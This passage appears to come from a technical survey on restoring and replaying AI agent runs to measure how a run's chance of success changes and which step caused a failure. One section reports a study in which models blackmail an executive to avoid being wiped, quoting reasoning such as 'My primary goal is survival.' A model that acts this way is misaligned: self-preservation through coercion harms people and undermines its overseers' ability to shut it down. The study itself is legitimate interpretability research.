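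*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares nine existing approaches. LangChain, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation and the workflow's progress but not the environment. Podman, E2B, CubeSandbox and DeltaBox save local files and processes but not data at outside services. SagaLLM and LogAct can correct changes at outside services but don't save running processes.

The Planarian system saves local files and processes directly, and for outside services it records how to undo each change. For example, before an agent deletes rows from a database, an intermediary program copies those rows. To return to an earlier state, Planarian applies the undo actions in reverse order and then restores the local machine.

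This works only for changes that have an undo action, and Planarian rejects other requests before they take effect. An agent under test may therefore be unable to send email, which changes its environment. The method also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a service can undo changes but cannot create separate branches of its data, Planarian blocks a forked copy of the agent from using that service, because the two branches would interfere with each other. The analyst can still explore the branches one after another.

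Tools of this kind are mostly meant to help agents recover from mistakes, which can conflict with measurement. When Planarian restores an earlier environment, it deliberately leaves the agent's context unchanged, so the context still includes what the agent tried and how that turned out. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context as well, taking the earlier outputs from a log, but the agent also writes itself a note with lessons from the abandoned attempt. Both features probably improve the next attempt, but they introduce error into an event tree because an agent with information about the earlier attempt is in a different state from the one that made the mistake.

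When *Agent libOS* (2026) forks an agent, it alters the copy for security reasons. It drops pending model actions and removes expired or revoked permissions, so the copy may be unable to do something that the original did.

### Identical inputs, different outputs

Even when an analyst has saved everything and set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next token, the output often varies, though in theory it should be fixed. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab.

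Computers round the numbers in a neural network, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch determines how the software splits up its sums. A user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Horace He found that the order in which a graphics processor's many cores finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, plays no part in ordinary language-model inference: the same batch of requests gives the same result every time.

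He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". He then used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fixed order, after some optimization, compared with 26 seconds without it.

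An analyst may not need to enforce identical outputs for all traffic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a system that enforces them only for the requests that need them, with overhead roughly proportional to those requests' share of traffic.

Hardware and batch size can also affect a model's results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, this variation disappeared.

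In one of their examples, the model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a second setup, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Such shifts can also change which token is sampled when the random seed is fixed. A sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens according to their probabilities, draws a random number, and picks the token whose part of the interval contains it. If "know" occupies the start of the interval, a draw of 0.48 selects "know" in the first setup and a different token in the second.

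*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that shifts in token probabilities may affect a model's performance at higher temperatures as well. Random rounding differences should mostly cancel out over many continuations, but a consistent difference might not. It is therefore safer to restart an agent on the same kind of hardware with the same number format.

### Exact repetition and fresh sampling

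An exact repetition reproduces every token and response in the original run. It requires restoring the position in the random number sequence along with the rest of the state, and the arithmetic must match. A fresh sample starts from the same state but uses new random numbers. It may end differently, but each possible ending must be as likely as it was for the original agent.

An analyst needs fresh samples to estimate a probability. If an agent has a 30% chance of success from some checkpoint, 100 exact repetitions will all succeed or all fail, so the estimate will be 1 or 0. Exact repetition is better for debugging a particular incident and for checking whether a checkpoint is complete.

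Comparing two actions from the same checkpoint often calls for something in between. In Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), *MAGMA-GEN*, a simulated robot tries alternative actions from one restored state. The researchers draw the random disturbances, such as an unstable grasp, once at the start of a stage and hold them fixed for all the alternatives. If X and Y are the results of two actions, then

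Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Shared disturbances tend to make both actions succeed or fail together, which raises the covariance of their outcomes and lowers the variance of the difference. With success rates of 50% and a correlation of 0.8, that variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so a fifth as many pairs of runs give the same precision. The gain shrinks if one branch uses more random numbers than the other, because later draws no longer correspond.

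Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, give a formal standard for restoring an environment. A test machine is "forkable" for h steps if any fixed sequence of h actions produces the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. For training, they kept 3,472 coding tasks that passed a consistency check with three reruns. Because the definition fixes the actions in advance, it covers only the environment and not how the model chooses its actions. A machine could meet it even if the restored model had lost its hidden reasoning and chose different actions.

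Exact repetition may not be possible with hosted models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with the same wording and seed, and none of four comparable calls reproduced the original output. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced it. The hosted sample is very small, and the service may have ignored the seed.

An analyst in that position has to compare distributions instead, which takes far more runs. Suppose uninterrupted agents succeed 50% of the time and restarted ones 40%. By the usual formula, detecting this difference with 80% probability takes nearly 400 runs of each kind.

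### How RESCUE checked its restarts

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (October 2026) ran one of the largest sets of restarts so far in *RESCUE*, which tested whether alarms about failing robots are worth acting on. They used two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a simulated arm. The models issue movements in short blocks, so the researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the model after each block, every 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and every 10 for π0.5. From 1,562 episodes they obtained 23,430 checkpoints. They ran 128,340 continuations from 10,083 of these checkpoints, loading each saved state into a fresh process.

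The researchers first checked whether replays with the same seed reproduced the recorded motion. In all 3,000 replays, the joint positions matched exactly. They then ran a stricter test, turning off the random disturbances and requiring the restored run to reproduce the rest of the original. This exposed a mismatch in the model's observations on tasks with simulated sensor noise, which comparing joint positions had not revealed. They corrected the software so that each continuation kept the sensor noise of its original run, and reran the affected continuations.

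The researchers added small random errors to the arm's movements to make the continuations vary. Without these errors, none of OpenVLA-OFT's 61 failed runs with a valid replay succeeded when the robot simply continued, as expected from exact repetitions of failures. Any chance of success measured for plain continuation with OpenVLA-OFT therefore came from the added errors. The researchers chose the size of these errors without calibrating it on real robots.

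The time limit turned out to be part of the state as well. Each episode had 220 steps, and a restored run received only the steps that the original had left. When the researchers tried giving restored runs a new deadline instead, the classification of 29 out of 55 failed π0.5 runs changed. (They ran this comparison before correcting the sensor noise, so the exact number is uncertain.)

### A missing component and a wrong probability

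Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that a checkpoint can seem correct and still be incomplete. They took 24 states from a test environment in which tool calls fail at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. They restored each state five times, and the copies matched the saved snapshot exactly. When the live run and its copies used the same seed, the five copies also behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the live run in 9 cases when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% did.

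The snapshot did not include the position in the random sequence. The live run had used some random numbers by the time of the checkpoint, but every copy restarted the sequence from the beginning. Once the researchers saved the position too, all 24 cases matched. Comparing the copies with one another could not have revealed the fault, because they all lacked the saved position. Comparing final results could not have revealed it either, because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded, so the results never differed.

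These copies are useless for estimating a branch probability. If the next call fails 20% of the time and every copy starts with the same seed, the call fails in all of the copies or in none. With a new seed for each copy, the estimate approaches 20% even without the saved position.

New seeds don't help when the missing component changes the probabilities. In the invented disk-space case, when an out-of-date listing arrives late on an overloaded server, the chance of both a missed recheck and a failed backup is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose the analyst saves the transcript and the files at this moment, but not the other programs that are overloading the server. Every continuation then runs without that load, and the estimated chance of a loss is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is 50 times too low.

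In the full tree, this error lowers the estimated probability of a permanent loss from 0.0064 per run to 0.00025, or from one run in 157 to one in 4,000. Running more continuations would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. For example, 1,000 continuations would produce about 5 losses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. The analyst could discover the error by comparing restarted runs with uninterrupted runs in which the listing also arrived late. In 40 runs of each kind, the agent would omit the recheck about 4 times in the restarted runs and about 20 times in the uninterrupted ones.

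## How the chance of success changes during a run

Once an analyst can restart an agent reliably, repeated restarts from one checkpoint show how good its prospects were at that moment. The success value V(t) is the probability that a run succeeds if it continues from the state after step t:

V(t) = P(success given sₜ).

The state includes the number of steps left. V(0) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and at the end of a run the value is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. A failed run that starts at 0.6 therefore loses 0.6 in total. The drops from one step to the next, V(t − 1) − V(t), add up to that loss if any rise counts as a negative drop.

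The value just before a step is the probability-weighted average of the values it could have just after. So it has no built-in tendency to fall, and a drop means the step turned out worse than average for this agent in this state.

In the invented disk-space case, success means that no needed file is permanently lost. The chance of success, V, starts at 0.994. It falls to 0.75 when an out-of-date listing arrives late on an overloaded server, to 0.5 when the agent deletes the file without rechecking, and to 0 when the backup fails. The agent's own action accounts for only the second drop. The first comes before the agent has done anything wrong, while the transcript still looks normal, and the largest comes from the failed backup. We can therefore use drops in V to find when a run became less likely to succeed, but not to decide who was to blame.

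### Estimating the value

The simplest way to estimate V, the chance of success from a given checkpoint, is to run K continuations from it, each with fresh random numbers, and take the fraction that succeed. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this estimate for partial solutions to mathematics problems. The estimate is unbiased, and no other unbiased estimate from the same K results has a lower variance. Its standard error is √(V(1 − V)/K), which is largest at V = 0.5.

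| Continuations per step | Standard error at V = 0.5 | Runs needed for 75 steps | Upper 95% limit for V if none succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 600 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 1,800 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 2,400 | 0.08 |

A drop is harder to measure than a single value because the estimates at both ends are uncertain. With 8 continuations at each end, the standard error of a drop is about 0.25. If the true value stayed at 0.5 through all 75 steps, about three of the steps would still appear to lose 0.5 or more by chance, so the largest measured drop would not mark a real change.

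Restarting a run from one step also provides little evidence about that step alone. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that resampling a step resamples every later random step too. Suppose a random choice at step 10 alone decides whether a run succeeds, with even odds. If the analyst restarts a failed run, half of the continuations succeed whether the restart is just before or just after step 3, so V did not change at that step. Restarting only from before step 3 would make the step seem to matter. V drops from 0.5 to 0 only at step 10.

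### Sharing information between steps

Neighboring steps usually have similar values, so combining them gives more precise estimates from the same number of runs. Sun and colleagues combine each step's estimate with the next step's, which is valid because V(t) is the average of the possible values of V(t + 1). In their simulation, 8 continuations per step with this method gave about the same precision as 10 without it. The gain is larger when the next value varies little.

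Sun and colleagues designed this method for training a program that scores partial solutions, where errors can average out over many examples. It is less suited to analyzing a single failed run. The combined estimate is unbiased only when averaged over all the next steps the agent might have taken, and in a failed run the step it actually took may be the one that caused the failure. Mixing that step's low value into the estimate for the step before makes the drop between them look smaller than it was.

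*Divergent Paths* (2026) instead estimates the value at any step from the history so far and a few finished runs of the same task whose results are known. This method needs no new continuations, but it can't detect a loss that left no trace in the history, such as the out-of-date listing.

Another approach is to assume that the value never rises and fit the closest curve that only falls or stays level. If three equally reliable estimates are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, the fitted values are 0.75, 0.375 and 0.375. This removes many false drops because it averages an estimate that is too low by chance with the higher one after it. It also removes real recoveries. If the value really rose from 0.25 to 0.5 before the agent failed, the fitted curve understates both the early loss and the later one.

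### A study of 47 failed coding runs

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for real coding tasks. The agent combined a simple harness, mini-swe-agent, with an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, and had a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs.

Most tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful. The agent solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28. The chance of success can't fall during a run on a task the agent never solves, and failures on tasks it almost always solves are rare accidents. Shen and colleagues therefore took failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, with at most three runs per task.

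To create checkpoints, they reran each run's recorded commands in a fresh container and compared the outputs and changed files with the originals. They dropped a run at the first mismatch, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. Of the 64 selected runs, 47 passed. The study therefore leaves out runs that printed unpredictable values, such as random tokens.

They then spent most of the continuations where the value seemed to change:

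1. Run 8 continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the next-to-last step.
2. Where neighboring checkpoints differ by at least 0.25, test the midpoint, and keep halving the interval until the drop lies within one step.
3. Raise both sides of the largest such drop to 32 continuations.
4. At the first checkpoint without a success, raise the number to 24. If all of them fail, search backward for the earliest step that also meets the standard for a point of no return.

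Each continuation received the recorded messages, the restored files and the remaining steps. The 47 curves required 15,576 continuations, an average of about 331 per run. About 55 per run were used to test steps that AI judges had marked as mistakes.

Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop on a fitted curve that never rises. The point of no return is the first step from which the upper 95% confidence limit for V stays at or below 0.15. With 24 continuations, a step meets this threshold only if none of them succeeds, which gives a limit of 0.10, because a single success raises the limit to 0.19. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a run with V = 0.15 would still succeed about one time in seven.

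The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the trajectory, and the point of no return came a median of 6 steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, so the agent was usually still exploring when its chance of success fell the most. The decisive step was a read in 81% of cases, but 75% of all steps were reads, so the type of action hardly helps to identify it.

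These medians are more reliable than the decisive step identified in any one run. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the fitted curves, it found the exact decisive step in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. Only 13 of the 47 final decisive drops had 32 continuations on both sides.

The step limit also affects the results. It cut off 31% of all continuations. Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage for ten runs, giving every continuation the full 100 steps, and the decisive step moved later in four of them. In two of those four, it moved to the very end, so part of the drop in the chance of success had come from running out of steps.

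A second, weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a similar median of 27% over 60 failed runs. But 58% of its continuations ran out of steps, and with the full step budget, the decisive step moved later in all ten runs the researchers checked. The 27% figure is therefore weak evidence that the agent's early decisions caused the failures.

A controller can also use the curves to decide when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run, limited to the remaining steps, has a success rate at least 0.10 above V. They found such a point in 30 of the 47 runs and carried out eight real restarts for each. Of these 240 restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

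In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, where restarting is the same as continuing, so any difference between the two is sampling error. In those runs, 26% of restarts succeeded, against an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, 49% of restarts succeeded, against 25% for continuing. The benefit of restarting at an intermediate step was therefore larger than the overall figure.

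### Sudden loss and slow erosion

To describe the shape of a failure, Shen and colleagues divide the largest drop on the fitted curve by the sum of all drops. They call the failure a cliff if this ratio is at least 0.5 and an erosion if it is lower. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. The point of no return came a median of 2 steps after the decisive step in cliffs and 13 steps after it in erosions.

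One of the cliffs occurred in a 57-step run on a bug that affected the spacing between subfigures in matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5, the agent read the code for the relevant class, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided that a different class must handle the spacing and ran a harmless search for it. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The agent did not edit any code until step 23, and the first visible error came at step 31.

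The damage came from the agent's new hypothesis, which stayed in the transcript and shaped everything that followed. The search command itself did no damage. The chance of success was probably not quite zero, since 1 of 16 continuations from step 17 succeeded.

In a 58-step run on sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the chance of success eroded. At step 5, 6 of 8 continuations succeeded. At step 7 the agent got the idea that a particular function was introducing invalid values, but 20 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. The agent pursued this idea for about twenty steps while the chance of success declined. The fitted chance was 0.38 at step 17, and the run reached its point of no return at step 28, six steps before the agent applied its mistaken fix.

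The largest single drop on this curve, at step 6, makes up only 20% of the total loss. Naming step 6 as the cause would be misleading, because most of the loss came later and the agent could have abandoned its idea at many points. Starting again was still a good option well into the run. After step 17, five of eight fresh runs succeeded.

### Following a line of reasoning sentence by sentence

A reasoning model may write many sentences before it acts, and an analyst can restart it after any of them. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* to find out why models resort to blackmail in a well-known test scenario. The model plays a company's email assistant and learns from its emails that the company plans to wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair.

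Macar and colleagues collected 20 lines of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For every sentence, they kept the text before it and let the model write the rest 100 times. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the same idea may reappear a few sentences later. The researchers therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They compared the distribution of outcomes in runs that never contained the idea with the distribution when the original sentence was present, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

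Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," were the easiest to eliminate, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the outcome, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. A change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 54% gives a divergence of about 0.003. Removing sentences that formed a plan, such as one to email the executive a threat, had larger effects.

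This is evidence that the stated wish to survive did not drive the blackmail. An unstated wish could still have driven it, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge, because resampling changes only the text, and a motive could be present in the model's internal state without appearing there. The emails about the wipe also remained in the prompt throughout, so the experiment measured the effect of stating the motive, not the effect of the threat itself.

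Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run. None of the three kinds changed the rate of blackmail much. The researchers then had the model generate many next sentences at the same point and chose ones with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated blackmail.

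The likely reason is that an inserted sentence often doesn't fit what comes before it, so the model ignores it or soon corrects it. In one example, the model has just noted that only the executive can start the wipe. The researchers insert "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model carries on quoting an email about his keycard. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11.4% of sentences generated at that point in the run. Sentences from the same model's other runs had no effect in 27.6% of cases, so the difference depends on how well a sentence fits the context, not on who wrote it.

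An analyst who inserts only handwritten text into a model's reasoning might conclude that the reasoning has little influence on the decision, when the model merely ignored an odd remark. Replacing an agent's action with one it would never have chosen carries the same risk. The run then continues from a history that is improbable for that agent, so its success rate may not reflect that of normal runs.

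Reasoning can also drift gradually, like an eroding run. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected reasoning that adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint and had the model continue from longer and longer openings of that reasoning, 100 times per opening. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as the openings got longer, with no single sentence causing most of the change.

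### Whether an alarm comes in time

Many systems have a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when a run seems to be failing. The alarm is useful only if something can still save the run. In the RESCUE study of simulated robots, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by continuing runs from saved checkpoints. They looked for the last checkpoint at which the robot still had at least a 50% chance of success. This comes earlier than a point of no return, because a robot with less than a 50% chance may still succeed.

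The answer depends on what the robot can do after the alarm. The main test of the OpenVLA-OFT model produced 66 failures. If the robot continued, only 14 of them had any checkpoint that met the standard, and the last one came at a median of step 44 out of 220. The researchers also tried a scripted recovery, in which the arm stops, releases its grip if necessary and pulls back before the model resumes control. When the robot could either continue or use this recovery, 34 of the failures had such a checkpoint, and the median rose to step 64.

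Recovery did not always help. In one test with a deliberately weakened robot, 51 of 87 failures met the standard when the robot continued, but only 41 did after the scripted recovery.

For robots that simply continued, every real monitor raised its alarm too late, after the last good checkpoint, in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. This alone does not prove that the monitors are bad at timing, because the good checkpoints ended so early that an alarm at a random moment also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

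Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated whether stopping the robot and starting again at each alarm is worthwhile. They measured savings and losses in resets, counting the running time of a typical successful episode as a tenth of a reset. A monitor that detects a lack of movement caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133. Stopping at that point saves 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm loses the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because it interrupts a run that would have succeeded and requires another attempt.

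A false alarm thus does about 14 times as much harm as a correct one does good, and only 14% of runs fail. The monitor would break even if it interrupted no more than 1.01% of successful runs, but it interrupted 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the start would do net harm if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%.

None of the 15 combinations of real monitor and test set showed a clear saving over never intervening. Standard measures of detection and timing still favored the same monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. Some of these measures overrate the monitors because every failure in the data ended at the time limit, so episode length alone identifies the failures.

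The result depends on the assumed costs and on how common failures are. With a weakened robot that failed 34% of the time, one monitor did reduce costs. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but they still showed no benefit in the two main tests.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared explaining a failure with preventing it, using language-model agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. In one test, a model read a complete failed run and replaced one action. In the other, it watched a run unfold and could replace one action just before an irreversible step, without knowing whether the run would fail.

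Canale and Soulis measured the effect of the replacement by restarting the agent five times with the new action and five times with the original one, then subtracting the original action's success rate from the new one's. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing finished runs but the weakest of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 percentage points lower on the same runs. Part of the gap may come from the rules, which give a live supervisor less information and fewer places to intervene.

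### Recoveries, lucky successes and hopeless tasks

In some failed runs, the chance of success rises before it falls. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, on the web framework Django, 2 of 8 continuations succeeded from step 60 and 8 of 8 from step 70. The chance of success then fell, and the agent passed the point of no return at step 93. Because the fitted curve cannot rise, it starts at only 0.40 and has no drop larger than about 0.16. The method therefore classed the run as an erosion, although the agent lost nearly all its chance of success within 23 steps.

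Of the 47 curves, 33 have a rise of at least 0.25 between neighboring estimates, but only two of these rises are clearly larger than sampling error. Two is probably an undercount, because moderate recoveries would be hard to distinguish from noise with 8 continuations per checkpoint. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used 32 continuations per checkpoint for 20 failed robot runs. They found clear rises and falls in 8 of the 20 when the robot used the scripted recovery, and in none when it simply continued.

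A run can recover even after a supposed point of no return. Shen and colleagues place that point at step 76 in a run on sphinx, a documentation tool, but all 8 continuations from step 96 succeeded. Their definition requires the value to stay low at every later step, but in practice they accept the first checkpoint that passes the test and then search only backward. Recovery is also possible when the value is low. If the true value at step 76 was 0.05, one in twenty continuations from there would still succeed.

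Successful runs can be just as misleading. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 52.9% within five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Many of its successes therefore came on tasks that it failed on other attempts. If V was 0.1 shortly before the end of a successful run, nine out of ten continuations from that point would have failed, and the agent may need fixing as much as an agent whose run failed.

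Canale and Soulis restarted 65 successful runs five times each from just before the first irreversible action, and only 41 succeeded again at least four times. The other 24 had not all succeeded by luck, because a run with a true success chance of 0.8 from that point would miss this standard about a quarter of the time.

Luck in this sense differs from the "Lucky Passes" of Sahoo and colleagues, who judged how orderly a coding run was and did not restart it. Only continuations can show whether a run succeeded by luck. An agent that tries one blind fix after another may produce a very disorderly transcript and still succeed nearly every time if it has enough steps, while another may work neatly toward a solution that depends on one fortunate guess.

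When the chance of success is low from the start, there may be no decisive step to find. Shen and colleagues consider a task hopeless for an agent if the agent's success rate on it is at most one in eight. One Django task passed their filter because two of its first eight runs succeeded. But none of 24 later fresh runs did, so the two successes were probably luck. An agent with a true success rate of 5% on a task would succeed at least twice in eight runs about 6% of the time.

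For one failed run on this task, the point of no return is step 0. The procedure still identifies step 16 as decisive and classes the failure as a cliff, because the fitted value falls from 0.05 to 0 in a single drop. The shape measure divides by the total loss, so even a very small loss can be classed as a cliff. An analyst should check V(0), the value at step 0, before looking for a decisive step. When it is this low, the useful finding is that the task is too hard for the agent.

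Predicting such failures early can save a lot of computation. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to predict eventual failure within the first rounds of a run, and stops runs that seem likely to fail. Errors accumulate over repeated checks. If each of six checks wrongly stopped 5% of the remaining successful runs, together they would stop 26%. The method therefore limits the total share of successful runs lost across all checks. The activations may only reflect the difficulty of the task, so an accurate early prediction does not mean that the agent's first steps caused the failure.

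## Which step caused the failure

A curve of success values shows when a run's chances fell, but the largest drop does not always occur at the action a developer needs to change to repair the agent. Most research on failure attribution instead defines the decisive step counterfactually, as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, express this formally. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the agents continue to the end. Let Z(t) be 1 if the new run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

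t* = the smallest t for which Z(t) = 1,

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*.

Which step counts as decisive depends on what counts as a correction. If any replacement were allowed, the first step of nearly every run would be decisive, because a good enough first action could make almost any run succeed, for example by writing out the whole solution. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring that the original step be an error. Someone therefore has to judge which steps were mistakes before running any counterfactual test.

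### What the definition assumes

The definition assumes that a correct alternative existed, but sometimes the agent could not have obtained the information it needed. The definition also covers only the agents' actions, so it excludes causes such as an out-of-date file listing or an access token that someone gave too many permissions before the run began.

It also assumes that success would have followed from the correction. But agents sample their actions, so Z(t) is random, and a single replay can mislead. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20% of continuations from each of the first five steps of a failed run, even if nobody changed anything. An analyst who tests the steps in order, once each, and stops at the first success has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of stopping within those five steps, even if the replacements make no difference. It is safer to compare two probabilities:

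gain(t) = P(success given the corrected action at t) − P(success given the original action at t).

The decisive step is then the earliest mistake with a gain above a chosen threshold. Canale and Soulis measured a similar gain for their shop agents.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the last assumption, that correcting one step is enough. It looks for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would produce the right result, though in practice it concentrates on single steps.

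### Four hard cases

A team of agents might have to report a foreign company's revenue in dollars. One agent finds the figure, another converts it, and a third checks the result.

Suppose the finder copies last year's figure at step 3 and the converter uses a wrong exchange rate at step 8. Either error alone makes the answer wrong. If the converter would repeat its error in every continuation, correcting only one of the two steps does not help, so no step meets the definition. Rafi and colleagues' version gives the set {3, 8}. If the converter makes its error only half the time, correcting step 3 succeeds in half of the continuations, while correcting step 8 still never succeeds. The test then attributes the failure to the finder alone. The BLAME benchmark, from *POIROT* (2026), was designed for runs with several faults in a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system. It counts a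 diagnosis as correct only if it names exactly the right set of faulty agents.

Now suppose the finder copies the wrong year at step 3 but fixes it at step 5, and the converter then uses the wrong rate at step 8. The error at step 3 did no harm. But a replay from a corrected step 3 also reruns the converter. If the converter usually gets the rate right, the replay usually succeeds, and the finder's error seems to have caused the failure. Measuring the gain from correcting step 3 avoids this mistake, because replays that keep the original step 3 succeed just as often.

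In another run, the finder's error at step 3 goes uncorrected, the conversion is right, and the checker approves the result at step 9. Correcting either step would have saved the run. Under the definition, step 3 is the cause because it came first, but this is only a convention. A developer might do better to improve the checker, which could then catch other agents' errors as well.

Finally, a run may drift into failure without any single wrong step, as in the erosions that Shen and colleagues found. If we correct the step where a bad idea first appears, the same idea may reappear two steps later. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be imprecise when a failure comes from many interacting errors.

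### When the largest drop is a different step

The two definitions of a decisive step also pick different steps in the case of the careless checker. Suppose the team's chance of success, V, is 0.8 before step 3. It rises to 0.9 if the finder copies the right year and falls to 0.5 if the finder copies the wrong one, because the checker catches half of such errors and the team then fixes them. In the failed run, V falls from 0.8 to 0.5 at step 3 and from 0.5 to 0 at step 9. The largest drop is at step 9, but step 3 is the earliest step whose correction would probably have saved the run.

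Researchers do not always distinguish these ideas. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) defines the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable (step 9 here). Yet it measures accuracy against the same benchmark labels as studies that look for the earliest correctable error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also looks for when the failure became inevitable, which is closer to a point of no return.

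A third option is to count only the part of a drop that comes from the agent's own action. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage, which is the expected result after an action, averaged over the environment's possible responses, minus the expected result before it. In the disk-space example, deleting the file without rechecking has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the later failure of the backup does not count against the agent.

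*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) estimates the advantage without running any continuations. It compares an action's probability under a model trained with reinforcement learning to its probability under an earlier version of the same model. If training made the action less likely, the action was probably a poor one. The method then selects the step with the lowest score as the decisive one. On part of the main attribution benchmark, this did about as well as a model trained specially for this task. The paper's proof assumes that training reached the best possible model for its objective, which outsiders can rarely check.

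### The Who&When benchmark and its labels

That benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems on questions that call for web searches, files and calculations. In 126 of the runs, software assembled the team of agents, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and can exceed 100 steps. Human experts labeled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the first AI judges identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

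A single label per run hides any disagreement between experts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement by having three experts independently label 289 runs collected from the same kinds of systems. The work took about 346 hours in all. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as causing the failure, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert marks a step, each of the other two has about a 48% chance of marking it too.

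Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of how the task should go. One might expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it equally reasonable to start by writing code. But the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and nobody told them to look for the earliest correctable error. They might have agreed more often if asked only for that error. The study therefore does not establish a maximum accuracy for Who&When, though the disagreement makes a score near 100% hard to interpret.

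The researchers also had language models label each run three times and ranked the steps by how often the models chose them. They compared this ranking with the experts' ranking on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are by counting reasonable answers as wrong. That probably explains some of the low scores on those benchmarks, but 0.44 is still far from agreement with the experts.

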